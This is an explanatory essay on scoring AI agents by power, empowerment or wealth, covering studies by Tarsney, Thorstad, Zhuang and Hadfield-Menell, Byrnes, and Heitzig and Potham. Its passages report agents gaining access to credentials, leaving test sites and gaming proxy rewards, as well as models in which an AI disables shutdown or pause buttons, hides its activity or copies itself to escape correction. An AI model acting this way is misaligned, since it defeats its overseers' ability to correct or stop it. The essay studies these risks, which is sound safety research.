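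The evidence from more realistic settings is weaker. Song and colleagues ran four models, already old by 2026, on WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing agents. On three kinds of site, the correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94, but each figure rests on only four models. On the shopping site the two were unrelated, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, which could easily be chance with so few points. Simpler measures, such as the number of different pages an agent visited, did worse.

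The empowerment score can reward a model for producing varied results even when it fails its tasks. On the imitation Reddit, Qwen2.5 left the test site for the real Reddit and other outside pages in 40% of its runs. It failed most of its tasks but still had a fairly high score, because its actions led to many different places. In a test of customer service for a shop, the smaller models invented commands and got back a variety of error messages, and the method counted that variety as influence. All the models did badly on that test. Money had a similar weakness as a score in a competition where every business lost money and the ranking mostly reflected how little each model had spent.

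A more promising use may be to spot when an agent gains access to something. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from one WebArena site, so that an agent had to find the username and password on another page. GPT-4o did so in 137 of 182 runs. Typing a valid password scored 0.154 bits on average, compared with −0.112 for an invalid one. (True empowerment can't be negative, so the minus sign is an error in the estimate.) The method had no built-in rule that passwords were important. A monitor of this kind could flag an agent that was gaining access it shouldn't have, without a list of everything that was off limits.

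Song and colleagues acknowledge that having more options isn't always better, since one strong job offer may be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. They also say that empowerment leaves out an agent's indirect influence on what others believe and decide, which is a serious gap in a score that was supposed to include influence over people. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* notes that the usual formula for empowerment doesn't extend directly to several agents who affect one another.

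In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives an example in which scoring each person's power separately produces a strange result. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and all of them would go along with any topping that one of them suggested. Each friend therefore has complete power over the pizza and would get the maximum score, even though they never ask for what they want and so never get it. Some researchers would rather apply the same formulas to the people around an AI system than to the system itself.

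### A choice that power cannot rank

Tarsney asked whether any measure of power could rank every pair of positions an agent might be in, in a way that matches what agents with unknown goals would choose. Tarsney treats an agent's power as the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each possible outcome.

If one position lets an agent bring about everything that another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it improves on the other position in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Extra money might come close to this, because it helps with most things. But Tarsney admits that such clear cases are rare, since most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

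The hard case needs only a small decision tree. Suppose a traveller will go to one of four cities, drawn from a hat that holds one slip for each. Before the draw, the traveller must choose between two tickets:

- The *veto* lets the traveller remove one city, which leaves three with a chance of 1/3 each.
- The *boost* lets the traveller add two extra slips for one city, which gives it a chance of 3/6 and each of the others 1/6.

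Now consider two travellers. One is easy to please, and would enjoy any of the cities except one. The other is hard to please, and would enjoy only one of them. If a city they enjoy is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, the tickets are worth:

| | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy traveller should take the veto ticket and the hard one should take the boost. Tarsney assumes only that no outcome is more likely than another to be an agent's favourite, that no pattern of preferences is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. These assumptions allow a population made up almost entirely of easy travellers, and also one made up almost entirely of hard ones. Whichever ticket a measure of power ranks higher, it will be wrong about one of these populations, and a measure that ranks them equally will be wrong about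 both. Tarsney's proof uses the same pair of options for any number of outcomes from three upwards.

POWER gives each ticket a number, but only after someone has chosen the goals to average over. If the value of each city is a random number between 0 and 1, the four cities will on average be worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, from worst to best. The veto removes the worst city, so its average is (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3, or 0.6. The boost gives (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 3 × 0.8)/6, which is also 0.6. The tickets tie with these goals, but a population with a larger share of picky travellers would favour the boost. A developer could publish the assumed goals along with the score, but the score would still depend on a judgement about what is worth wanting, which measuring power was supposed to avoid.

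The problem shrinks as power becomes nearly absolute. Imagine a third ticket that lets the traveller name a city and gives a 97% chance of going there and a 1% chance of going to each of the others. The hard traveller would get 0.97 from it, far more than from either of the other tickets. The easy traveller would get 0.99, which is 0.01 less than from the veto, and no traveller could lose more than that. If the 97% became 100%, nobody could lose anything. Tarsney concludes that power is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute control, and much less informative in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people fall far short of that. Power would therefore work well as a score for identifying a would-be dictator, but developers will usually need to compare agents whose power is more like that of two shopkeepers, and it would work poorly for that.

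### Thorstad's objections

Some researchers have used the theorems of Turner and colleagues to argue that advanced AI agents would try to take power from humanity. The philosopher David Thorstad raises three objections to this argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

The theorems about POWER concern something much milder than taking over the world. An agent with more POWER is in a better position to reach its goals, and those goals might be to help people or to drink green tea. An agent can want to keep its options open without being willing to disempower everyone else to do so. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

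Thorstad also objects to counting goals. The theorems concern what happens under most ways of swapping an agent's rewards around, but an agent acts on the rewards it has. Given a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, Thorstad would help. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of swaps that favour crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad more likely to commit one. Training shapes an AI agent's values much as upbringing shapes a person's, and the theorems include no model of training.

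Turner and colleagues already acknowledged that some goals are more likely than others, because designers try to specify good ones, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. But designers may find it hard to specify a goal that gives an AI no reason to seek power in a harmful way. Tarsney adds that if developers can't be sure what an agent wants, even a 50% chance that it would seek power is enough to worry about. I think that justifies caution, but Thorstad is right that the share of possible goals that give an agent reason to seek power is not the probability that a trained agent will seek it. We would need to know how training produces goals to estimate that probability.

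Neither objection seriously weakens the case for power as a score, because a score only has to describe an agent's position, whatever the agent's goals. A locksmith, for example, can open most of the doors in a town regardless of what the locksmith wants.

Thorstad's remaining objection does affect the score. The model treats shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so it offers few options. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there. Developers could then make agents safe by giving them access to Dreamland, which is hard to believe.

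A natural response is that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as equivalent. Thorstad has some sympathy with this, but points out that it gives up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive in the first place. With random rewards between 0 and 1, a single shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2 and an empowerment of zero. Dividing it into nine states that the agent can stay in, each with its own reward, raises POWER to 9/10 and empowerment to 3.17 bits. Giving all nine the same reward returns POWER to 1/2, but empowerment stays at 3.17 bits unless someone also decides that the sensors should not distinguish one sheep from another.

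## The case that wealth and power are only means

Some critics think money and influence are worth having only for what people do with them. That alone doesn't make them bad scores, since a thermometer reading has no value of its own either and doctors still find it useful. The critics also have to show that using a means as the score causes trouble. They have argued that wealth can grow without anything getting better, that an agent pursuing wealth for its own sake never has enough, and that such an agent will sacrifice whatever the score leaves out.

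### Dworkin's book

Dworkin (1980), in *Is Wealth a Value?*, answered Posner's case for wealth maximisation with an example. Derek owns a book that he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. Before they can bargain, a tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, who pays nothing. By Posner's measure society is now $1 richer, because Amartya values the book more than Derek does. Dworkin thought society was no better off in any respect.

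Dworkin's argument goes further than a complaint about theft, because he denied that there was any gain to weigh against the unfairness. Someone who objected only to the theft could accept that society gained $1 and say that it lost something more important in fairness.

One answer is that Posner would not allow it, because he tells courts to leave people to trade when trading is cheap, and a society that permits theft will probably end up poorer. Dworkin anticipated this. He reads Posner as recommending markets because a sale is good evidence that the buyer values the thing more than the seller does. When bargaining would cost too much, Posner tells the judge to work out what the market would have done and impose that result. In the story we already know both prices, so we don't need a sale to show who values the book more. And Dworkin's question, whether extra wealth is an improvement when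 nothing else improves, doesn't depend on how often theft makes societies richer.

In *The Value of Wealth*, Posner (1980) replied to his critics Dworkin and the legal scholar Anthony Kronman in the same issue of the *Journal of Legal Studies*. By 1990 Posner was defending wealth maximisation mainly on pragmatic grounds, as a workable guide for judges. Dworkin's narrow point, that wealth isn't valuable in itself, had largely survived.

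Wealth can still be a means to something else, and Dworkin listed three ways this could work. Extra wealth might cause other improvements without anyone intending them, as when growth lifts the poorest out of poverty. It might make an improvement possible that somebody still has to choose, such as a clinic paid for by a tax. Or it might be a "false target", meaning that a society might get closer to happiness by aiming at wealth than by aiming at happiness directly, as an archer aims to one side to allow for the wind. A false target is a proxy, and it is useful only while the relationship between wealth and happiness stays the same.

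Dworkin's objection doesn't defeat Suleyman's test, because the test uses making $1 million only as evidence of what an AI can do. One can accept the test without believing that the world is better because the AI has the money. The objection does count against using wealth to rank AI systems as better or worse.

Power is harder to dismiss as only a means, at least for people. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a fasting person and a starving person may eat equally little, but the fasting person could choose to eat. People may therefore value having an option even if they never use it, though it is less clear what software would gain from one.

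### When the means becomes the goal

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would try to acquire resources whatever their designers had built them to do. He called this one of several "basic drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalized this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the things that improve their chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Money is an obvious candidate, since it would help an agent that wants to cure malaria as well as one that wants to count the grains of sand on a beach.

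Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, but filing keeps them out of trouble, which helps with almost everything else they want. A final goal can also limit an instrumental one. Once people have filed one return, they have no reason to file a second. Similarly, a shopkeeper who needs $8,000 for a new roof can stop saving at $8,000 and spend the money on the roof. An agent whose final goal is net worth has no amount at which it can stop. It would spend $8,000 only if it expected to get more than $8,000 back, and its ten-millionth dollar would raise its score as much as its first.

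A wealth score therefore makes an agent's main goal something that Omohundro and Bostrom expected to be a side effect. Bostrom also argued that agents generally have a reason to stay in operation and to prevent changes to their final goals, because they would do less to achieve their current goals if those goals were changed. If so, an agent that runs a shop for profit would have some reason to resist an owner who wanted it to start caring about the neighbours.

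The agent wouldn't necessarily act on that reason. Bostrom was mainly discussing a hypothetical superintelligence, far better at planning than any person. A delivery agent in a two-hour simulation can have the goal of making unlimited money and do nothing more harmful than choose the best-paid orders. Checking an agent's bank balance afterwards also doesn't give it the goal of making money. Even training an agent on profit may give it a different goal that went along with profit during training, such as getting praise from the owner.

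Pursuing money without limit can also be harmless when the best way to get it is to be useful. A bakery company may seek as much profit as possible and end up selling many good loaves. Its shareholders then spend the profit on holidays and school fees, so money is the company's goal but only a means for them. An AI system could likewise pursue money as a goal while its owners use it as a means, provided that the owners actually receive the money and the system's earnings don't depend on harming others.

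A less obvious danger arises when people mix a means into a score that still includes the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a small mathematical example, which can be illustrated with a charity that builds clinics. The charity first needs a permit, which has a 1 in 100 chance of arriving each week. Then it must spend at least one week on fundraising, which annoys people and is worth −1. After that it opens a clinic, worth 100, and goes back to waiting for the next permit. The cycle takes 102 weeks on average and is worth 99, or about 0.97 a week.

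A trustee notices that fundraising leads to clinics and scores each week of it at +5 instead of −1. The usual cycle now earns 105 points in 102 weeks, or about 1.03 a week, but a charity that starts fundraising and never stops earns 5 a week. That charity opens no clinics, and its real value is −1 a week, the worst possible result. A clinic still earns 20 times as many points as a week of fundraising. But the charity can fundraise every week and can open a clinic only about once every two years, so endless fundraising scores higher.

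Marklund and colleagues proved that in their example any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, leads to this worst result once the real goal is valuable enough and rare enough. They expect, but did not prove, similar trouble where the most valuable outcomes are hard to repeat and some step towards them is easy to repeat but worth little in itself. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A patient who recovers will leave, so the therapist earns the most reward by arranging one-minute successes forever.

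In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Researchers trained an agent with a reward learned from human feedback, which gave credit for getting closer to the key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Earning money may be like the ladder, because there is nearly always another sale to make, while the things people want money for, such as a house or a cured illness, come much less often.

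### What the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied an agent whose goal omits some features of the world that people value. In their model, people want more of every feature, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. If the agent settles into a final state, every feature its goal omits will be at its lowest possible level.

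The proof is short. Suppose one of the omitted features is still above its minimum. The agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something its goal includes, and get a higher score. It therefore hasn't reached its final state.

Suppose a shop has 10 units of effort to divide between sales and service. Its real value is ln(1 + sales) + ln(1 + service), so each extra unit spent on either one adds less than the one before. The best split is 5 and 5. An agent takes over when the split is 2 for sales and 8 for service, and it is scored only on sales.

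| Effort on sales (the agent's score) | Effort on service | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 3.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.40 |

The score and the real value rise together at first, so an owner who checked early would be pleased with both. After 5 and 5, the score keeps rising while the value falls to well below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a model of a social media feed with four valued features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. Whichever two the agent maximised, overall value eventually fell below its starting level.

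The shop's value stops falling at 2.40 only because service can't go below zero. If the agent could do something worse than ignore customers, such as selling their phone numbers, it might push service to −0.9 and put 10.9 into sales. The value would then be 0.17. With service at −0.99, the value would be −2.12, and it would keep falling without limit as service approached −1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that losses can grow without limit if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, and if at least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

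These results depend on the assumption that service always uses up resources and never helps sales. That assumption often fails in real shops, because customers tend to return to a shop that treats them well. If takings equal the effort on sales multiplied by the effort on service, a split of 10 and 0 brings in nothing, while a split of 5 and 5 brings in 25, the maximum. An agent that cared only about takings would then choose what the owner wants.

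Money is therefore a better proxy than the theorem makes it look, because it depends on many of the things people care about. An agent pursuing money could still neglect anything that doesn't affect the shop's revenue, such as defects that customers never discover and costs that fall on other people, so the shop's neighbours are in more danger than its regular customers. The meta-review from NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), also noted a concern about how far the paper's results apply to real settings. Power offers less protection than money, because an agent can gain control over people who never agreed to it and got nothing in return.

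### Correcting the score in time

Silver and Sutton would handle omissions by letting users keep adjusting which signals the agent pursues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give this idea some support by proving that, in their model, a person who can replace the agent's goal at regular intervals can keep the real value rising. The person does this by choosing the features that currently add the most value for the resources they use. When the shop's split is 2 for sales and 8 for service, extra sales effort adds value at a rate of 1/3 per unit and extra service effort at 1/9, so the owner should ask for more sales effort. At 5 and 5 the two rates are equal, and the owner should tell the agent to stop.

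The guarantee has three conditions. The agent must not waste resources, for example by wrecking the service for a tiny gain in sales. If it might do that, the owner's safest choice is to turn it off immediately. The agent must also change things slowly relative to how often the owner checks. If it shifts one unit a month and the owner looks monthly, the shop can stop at 5 and 5, but if it shifts eight units in the first month, the shop will already be at 10 and 0 when the owner first looks. The agent must also not interfere with the owner's ability to change its goal.

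In his 2025 argument against Silver and Sutton, Steven Byrnes in effect predicts that a very capable agent would break this last condition. Their adjustable network chooses a goal by combining signals, perhaps a hundred of them, in any proportions. Byrnes thinks every combination would lead to dangerous behaviour if a powerful enough agent pursued it, so a clever way of choosing among them wouldn't help. An agent that maximised a user's fitness readings, for instance, might do best by forcing the user to exercise forever.

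User feedback is supposed to catch such mistakes. Developers already work in roughly this way, watching an agent misbehave, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects the method to keep working for a while, but it would fail once an agent could foresee the correction. An agent that expects its owner to change its reward or shut it down can plan around that, which Byrnes compares to packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. It might hide what it is doing or copy itself to a computer that the owner doesn't control.

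Byrnes exempted the chatbots of the time from this argument because they got most of their habits from imitating human writing. If one of them was kind, that was some evidence that the kindness was more than an act. The argument applies to agents that learn nearly everything from reward, as Silver and Sutton propose. Rewarding such an agent for profit would give it no reason to care about customers, though it might well learn that seeming to care is profitable.

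Silver had already offered a partial answer on a DeepMind podcast. If a system's overall goal is to support human well-being, and it responds to signs of distress, it should change course long before it covers the world in paperclips, the standard example of a simple goal taken too far. Silver added that there was still a lot of research to do. The answer works if the system treats distress as information about what people want. A system whose goal is only to stop the signs of distress could do so by keeping people from complaining.

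Others reply that companies will have to solve the problem because an agent that cheats on its tasks isn't much use to them. Commercial pressure should remove the cheating that customers notice, but it may do less about cheating that looks like success or that happens in unusual situations nobody tested. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, mostly from the researchers who saw it. They conclude that building on models trained on vast amounts of internet data has not stopped AI systems from exploiting loosely specified goals, and can make the problem worse.

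Developers could also shorten the agent's time horizon. An agent that cares only about today's income has no reason to plan a takeover or to do maintenance that would only help later. Byrnes accepts that short-term rewards would reduce the danger, but objects that using them means giving up long-range planning, which was a large part of the appeal of Silver and Sutton's proposal.

Byrnes claims that every combination of signals is dangerous, and supports this with examples rather than a proof. The claim is probably too strong for an agent that plans no better than a competent shopkeeper, because the owner can still notice a problem and step in. The claim becomes more plausible as agents get better at anticipating their owners. Byrnes thinks that a safe reward probably exists but nobody has found it yet.

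### Repairs to the score

People who still want to use money as the score can try to restrain the agent. The simplest restraint is the law, which Suleyman added to his test in 2026. Developers can then rely on existing law instead of writing their own list of forbidden actions, and even a crude rule can help a lot. Suppose the law requires the shop to put at least 3 units of effort into service. An agent that cares only about sales will put 7 units into sales and 3 into service, for a value of 3.47. That recovers about 90% of what the shop lost by neglecting service, and a minimum of 1 unit would recover about half. But legislators have to anticipate that service needs protecting, and they wrote most laws with human offenders in mind.

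The evaluator also has to decide how breaking the law affects the score. If one offence in 20 leads to a $10,000 fine, the average fine per offence is $500, so an agent that gains $2,000 each time still profits. To make the law a real limit, the evaluator has to throw out any result obtained by breaking it. The law then works somewhat like the rules of a game, but unlike a chess player, a rich enough agent could hire lobbyists to change the rules.

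A cap sets how much is enough. If the owner caps sales at 5, the agent that started at 2 and 8 can stop at the best split. But to choose 5, the owner needs to know what service is worth, and a money score was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary. The agent may also keep accumulating money past the cap. If its goal is to have $1 million on 31 December, it can improve its chances by holding $1.2 million in case something goes wrong, and by making sure that nobody can freeze the account. The owner would have to limit what the agent may hold and do, as well as how much counts towards its score.

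Penalties add the missing item to the score with a weight, and a single fixed weight can fail badly. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for each unit of sales and *p* points for each unit of service. If *p* is 0.9, it puts all 10 units into sales. If *p* is 1.1, it puts all 10 into service. If *p* is exactly 1, it has no preference, so no value of *p* reliably produces 5 and 5. A weight that falls as service improves would work, but someone has to decide how fast it falls. The result is a points table much like the one in bridge, except that these points have to match what the service is really worth.

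Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered an agent that must leave everything outside its goal unchanged. In their model, with a suitably chosen goal, any rise in the agent's score is then a real improvement. Nobody has to decide how much the omitted features are worth, but the agent has to know what they are, and they acknowledge that the list is probably long and partly unknown. The rule can also be too strict. In the shop, sales can never rise above 2 if service has to stay at 8. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get around this by combining the rule with regular updates. At each step, the person lets the agent trade the feature that currently matters most against the one that matters least. In the model this eventually reaches the best possible state, but the person has to supply new rules at every step.

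The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom suggested in 1991 that a weak bonus or a flat salary may work better than a strong incentive when much of a worker's job goes unmeasured. Paying people for a task that is easy to measure draws their effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. If teachers' pay depends on test results, for example, they have a reason to spend less time on anything the tests miss. Similarly, a shop manager on a salary might happily divide effort equally between sales and other work, but a large enough sales bonus would push the manager towards putting all of it into sales.

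This approach needs the fewest new rules, but it relies on a worker who acts sensibly without a bonus. An agent that only maximises its score would choose the same plan whether each dollar earned it a tenth of a point or a whole point, because the ranking of plans would not change. A weak incentive can restrain an agent only if something besides money also influences its choices. In language models, habits learned from human writing may have this influence, and developers can penalise a model during training for drifting too far from them. Developers would then have to decide which habits to keep and how much profit to give up for them.

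## The case for scoring people's power instead of the machine's

An AI agent scored on its own power has a reason to take control away from people. Some researchers propose scoring the agent on people's power instead, so that it does well only when people can do more. They hope such an agent could help without having to work out what anyone wants, because being able to do more is useful whatever a person's goals are.

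In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argued for scoring an AI on people's power instead of its own. Wealth, health and knowledge help with nearly every final goal, so an AI that gave people more of them would not need a detailed model of human values. In Cannell's view, a selfish AI and an altruistic one could share almost their whole design. Both would predict possible futures and estimate an agent's empowerment in each, meaning how far that agent's actions determine what happens next. They would differ only in whose empowerment they estimated. Cannell also expected the score to withstand Goodhart's law, because the best long-term plans for most goals would follow the same path. Such convergence is plausible for staying alive and saving money, but less so for Tarsney's two tickets, where travellers with different tastes need different options.

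Cannell's evidence came from small simulations, including one by Franzmeyer and colleagues. Their assistant tried to keep as many positions as possible within another agent's reach. It opened a door for that agent and, if it planned far enough ahead, moved out of the way. With a shorter planning horizon, the assistant blocked the other agent from entering a narrow tunnel, even though the tunnel led to a large reward.

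### From one user to the people nearby

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposed training assistants to maximise the influence of a human's actions on the world. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier paper, tried the idea on language models that help people write code. They reasoned that programmers have little influence while typing predictable lines, so an assistant should write those lines and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

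The researchers took existing programs, cut each one at a random point, and had a language model estimate how likely the code after the cut was. The assistant learned to write the longest stretch of that code whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6. The running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.55, so with a threshold of 0.8 the assistant writes three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

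Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained one that stopped after 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and 78% said they would rather use the trained one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, of which people accepted 8.1%, while the untrained one made about 333, of which they accepted 6.2%. But the trained assistant's suggestions were also about half as long, so people may have preferred it because they had less to read. The training signal also measured empowerment only roughly, since a line can be hard to predict without being important.

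Empowering one person can also disempower another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, built simulated grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to raise the user's empowerment, then checked whether this left the bystander with less empowerment than a reference assistant did, such as one that acts at random. It did in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the setup. The assistant had no reason to harm the bystander, but moving a box out of the user's way can put it in the bystander's. A score that covered everyone would include the bystander's loss, though it would need a rule for weighing that loss against the user's gain.

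### One person's power

Heitzig and Potham proposed a score of this kind in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they rebuilt it from axioms, conditions they think any acceptable measure should meet.

The calculation starts with one person and one possible goal, defined as a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the person is at home. The person's capability *C* is 1 if the world is already in one of those states. Otherwise it is the average of *C* one step later, multiplied by a discount γ slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a 90% chance of getting home in exactly three steps gives *C* = 0.9 × 0.99³, or about 0.87. The AI needs a model of what the person would do if they wanted to go home, but it doesn't need to know whether they want to.

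The axioms for *C* require it to depend only on how likely different courses of events are. It must be 0 only when the goal is out of reach and 1 only when the person has attained it. Before then, it must depend only on the chances one step later and rise smoothly as they improve. A possibility that two situations share must not affect which ranks higher. Several formulas would satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest.

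A person's power is then

*I* = log<sub>2</sub> Σ *C*<sup>ζ</sup>

where the sum runs over all the goals the person might have. The axioms here do more of the work. Every goal counts equally, and power rises smoothly with the chance of attaining any of them. Goals with the same chance in two situations don't affect which situation ranks higher, and adding an impossible goal changes nothing. Shifting some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, which forces ζ above 1. A delay that shrinks all the chances by the same factor must leave rankings alone. If a person's life splits into two unrelated parts, the power in each must add up, which is where the logarithm comes from.

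The table uses ζ = 2 and ignores the discount. Each outcome counts as one goal.

| What the person can do | Chance of each goal | Power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two certain outcomes | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing, and the outcome is certain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose between two coin tosses, with four outcomes in all | ½ each | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing, and chance picks one of four outcomes | ¼ each | −2 | 0 |

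In the third row, the sum is 4 × (½)², or 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. A person choosing between two coin tosses therefore scores the same as somebody with no choice in a predictable world. This result depends on setting ζ to 2, but the axioms allow any ζ above 1. Heitzig and Potham prefer 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. A free choice among four outcomes scores 2 bits, and leaving the same four to chance scores −2.

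### Many people over a long time

The next formula combines everyone's power into a total:

*P* = −log<sub>2</sub> Σ 2<sup>−ξ*I*</sup>

The total can depend on how much power people have, but not on who has it. It must rise when anyone gains power, and the ranking of options must not depend on people the choice doesn't affect. Adding an all-powerful person must change nothing. The axioms about delay and unrelated parts of life also apply in similar forms, though the second applies only to a population of one. To complete the formula, Heitzig and Potham need only one of two further conditions. Either moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, or some losses are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them.

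Suppose a user and a bystander have 3 bits of power each, and ξ is 1. The total is −log<sub>2</sub>(1/8 + 1/8), or 2. If an assistant raises the user to 5 bits and lowers the bystander to 1, the total falls to −log<sub>2</sub>(1/32 + 1/2), or about 0.91. An assistant scored only on the user's power would have gained 2 bits. With the bystander at 1 bit, the total would stay below 1 however much power the user gained.

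ξ determines how much weight the AI gives to equality. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham asked for a ξ of at least 1 and used 1, but the 2026 axioms permit any positive number. With ξ at 0.1, the two situations above score −0.70 and −0.71, so a developer could satisfy every axiom and still build an AI that gives little weight to inequality.

Even a ξ of 1 does not always protect a person's last bit of power. If two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can make up for taking the other's. But if three people start with 1 bit each, and two rise to 3 bits while the third drops to 0, the sum inside the logarithm falls from 1.5 to 1.25 and the total rises. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to a million others would take a ξ of about 20, by the condition Heitzig and Potham derive.

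The score also has to cover the future. The axioms for time require that power now count for more than the same power later, and that two futures with the same beginning be compared only by what follows it. Of the three forms these axioms allow, Heitzig and Potham choose the one that favours steady power. With the remaining parameters at 1 and no discount, two periods at 2 bits together score 1, while a period at 3 bits followed by one at 1 bit scores 0.68. They make a similar choice about risk, so that the AI prefers a reliable future to a gamble with the same average score.

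The AI chooses its actions at random, giving each a probability proportional to 2<sup>β*Q*</sup>, where *Q* is the long-term score it expects after taking that action. With β at 5, an action that is 1 bit better than another is 32 times as likely, and one that is 0.1 bits better is 1.4 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham want this randomness because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an AI that maximised it fully might sacrifice them. The randomness helps with small errors, but if a mistake makes a disastrous plan look 3 bits better than the only alternative, the AI will still choose it more than 99.9% of the time.

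### What the AI would do

Heitzig and Potham expect an AI with this score to follow instructions, accept correction and hesitate before irreversible changes. They proved parts of this in very small models, simulated one case and argued for the rest in words.

The case for obedience comes from an example in the 2025 paper, in which an AI can do either of two tasks. If it does one without asking, the person has 0 bits of power. If it offers two unlabelled buttons, the person has to guess, with a ½ chance of getting the task they want, and has −1 bit. Labelled buttons give a perfectly rational person 1 bit. The AI therefore does best to label the buttons and do what the person asks. Heitzig and Potham later proved a more general result for one perfectly rational person. An AI that can bind itself in advance never does worse by committing to the best plan it would otherwise have followed, because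 the person can then plan around it.

They also showed when the AI would ask for confirmation. Suppose a person presses the wrong button 10% of the time, and γ is 0.99. If the AI obeys at once, the person's capability for either task is 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.96, because it catches most mistakes. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, because the person has to wait longer and may press the wrong button while confirming a correct order.

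The AI would also limit how many options it offered. In the paper's model of people who make mistakes, a moderately rational person has 2.4 bits of power with 19 options but only 1.5 bits with 100. Standard empowerment would score the 100 options higher.

The result on correction is less reassuring. Heitzig and Potham gave the AI a pause button and a destroy button, and let it disable either. It usually disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It leaves the pause button working unless its help is very valuable or it expects people to pause it often. In their numerical example, where its help is worth 10 bits, the AI allows pausing only if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11. But that calculation uses the number of bits, while their formula uses 2 raised to that number. With the formula as stated and the parameters at 1, the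 limit is about 1 in 3 for help worth 2 bits and about 1 in 1,000 for help worth 10 bits. As people depend more on the AI, it becomes less likely to let them interrupt it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it might break down at any time, which should discourage it from making people dependent.

The only learning simulation, in the 2025 paper, had one robot and one person in a small grid. A locked door stood between the person and a goal the robot didn't know about. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. The result is encouraging, but Franzmeyer's assistant had already done something similar, and a simulation with only one person couldn't test the rule for sharing power. Heitzig and Potham ran no learning experiments for the 2026 version and plan a companion paper on larger systems. They argue only informally that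 the AI would respect social norms and usually share resources equally.

### Which goals, and whose

Banks record how much money people have, but no institution records what people could have achieved if they had wanted something else, so the AI has to calculate that from its own model of the world and of human behaviour. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in the model, or in the choice of goals, could lead to "wishful thinking". For example, an AI that overestimated how well people understood a new machine would score their power too high.

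The choice of goals can reverse a ranking even when the model is perfect. Tarsney's traveller, for example, has to choose between vetoing one of four cities and boosting the chance of one. With ζ at 2, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives:

| Goals counted | Veto (bits) | Boost (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching each particular city | −1.17 | 0 |
| Avoiding each particular city | 2 | 1.47 |

An AI would give people boosts if it counted only the first set of goals, and vetoes if it counted only the second. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the set of goals can distort the score, for instance if it divides some goals into more variations than others. They offer the alternative, among others, of making every possible state of the world a goal. For the travellers, that amounts to the first row, so it would settle the question in favour of the picky ones. The result would also depend on how finely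 the model divides the world into states.

The total also depends on how many people are counted. With ξ at 1, one person with 3 bits gives a total of 3, and adding a second person with 3 bits lowers it to 2. Adding someone with no power lowers it much further, so an AI that could influence who counts would have a reason to leave out people with little power. In very large settings, Heitzig and Potham expect problems about population and about who counts as human. Cannell thought the group might widen to include animals or even the dead, depending on how broadly the AI recognised agents.

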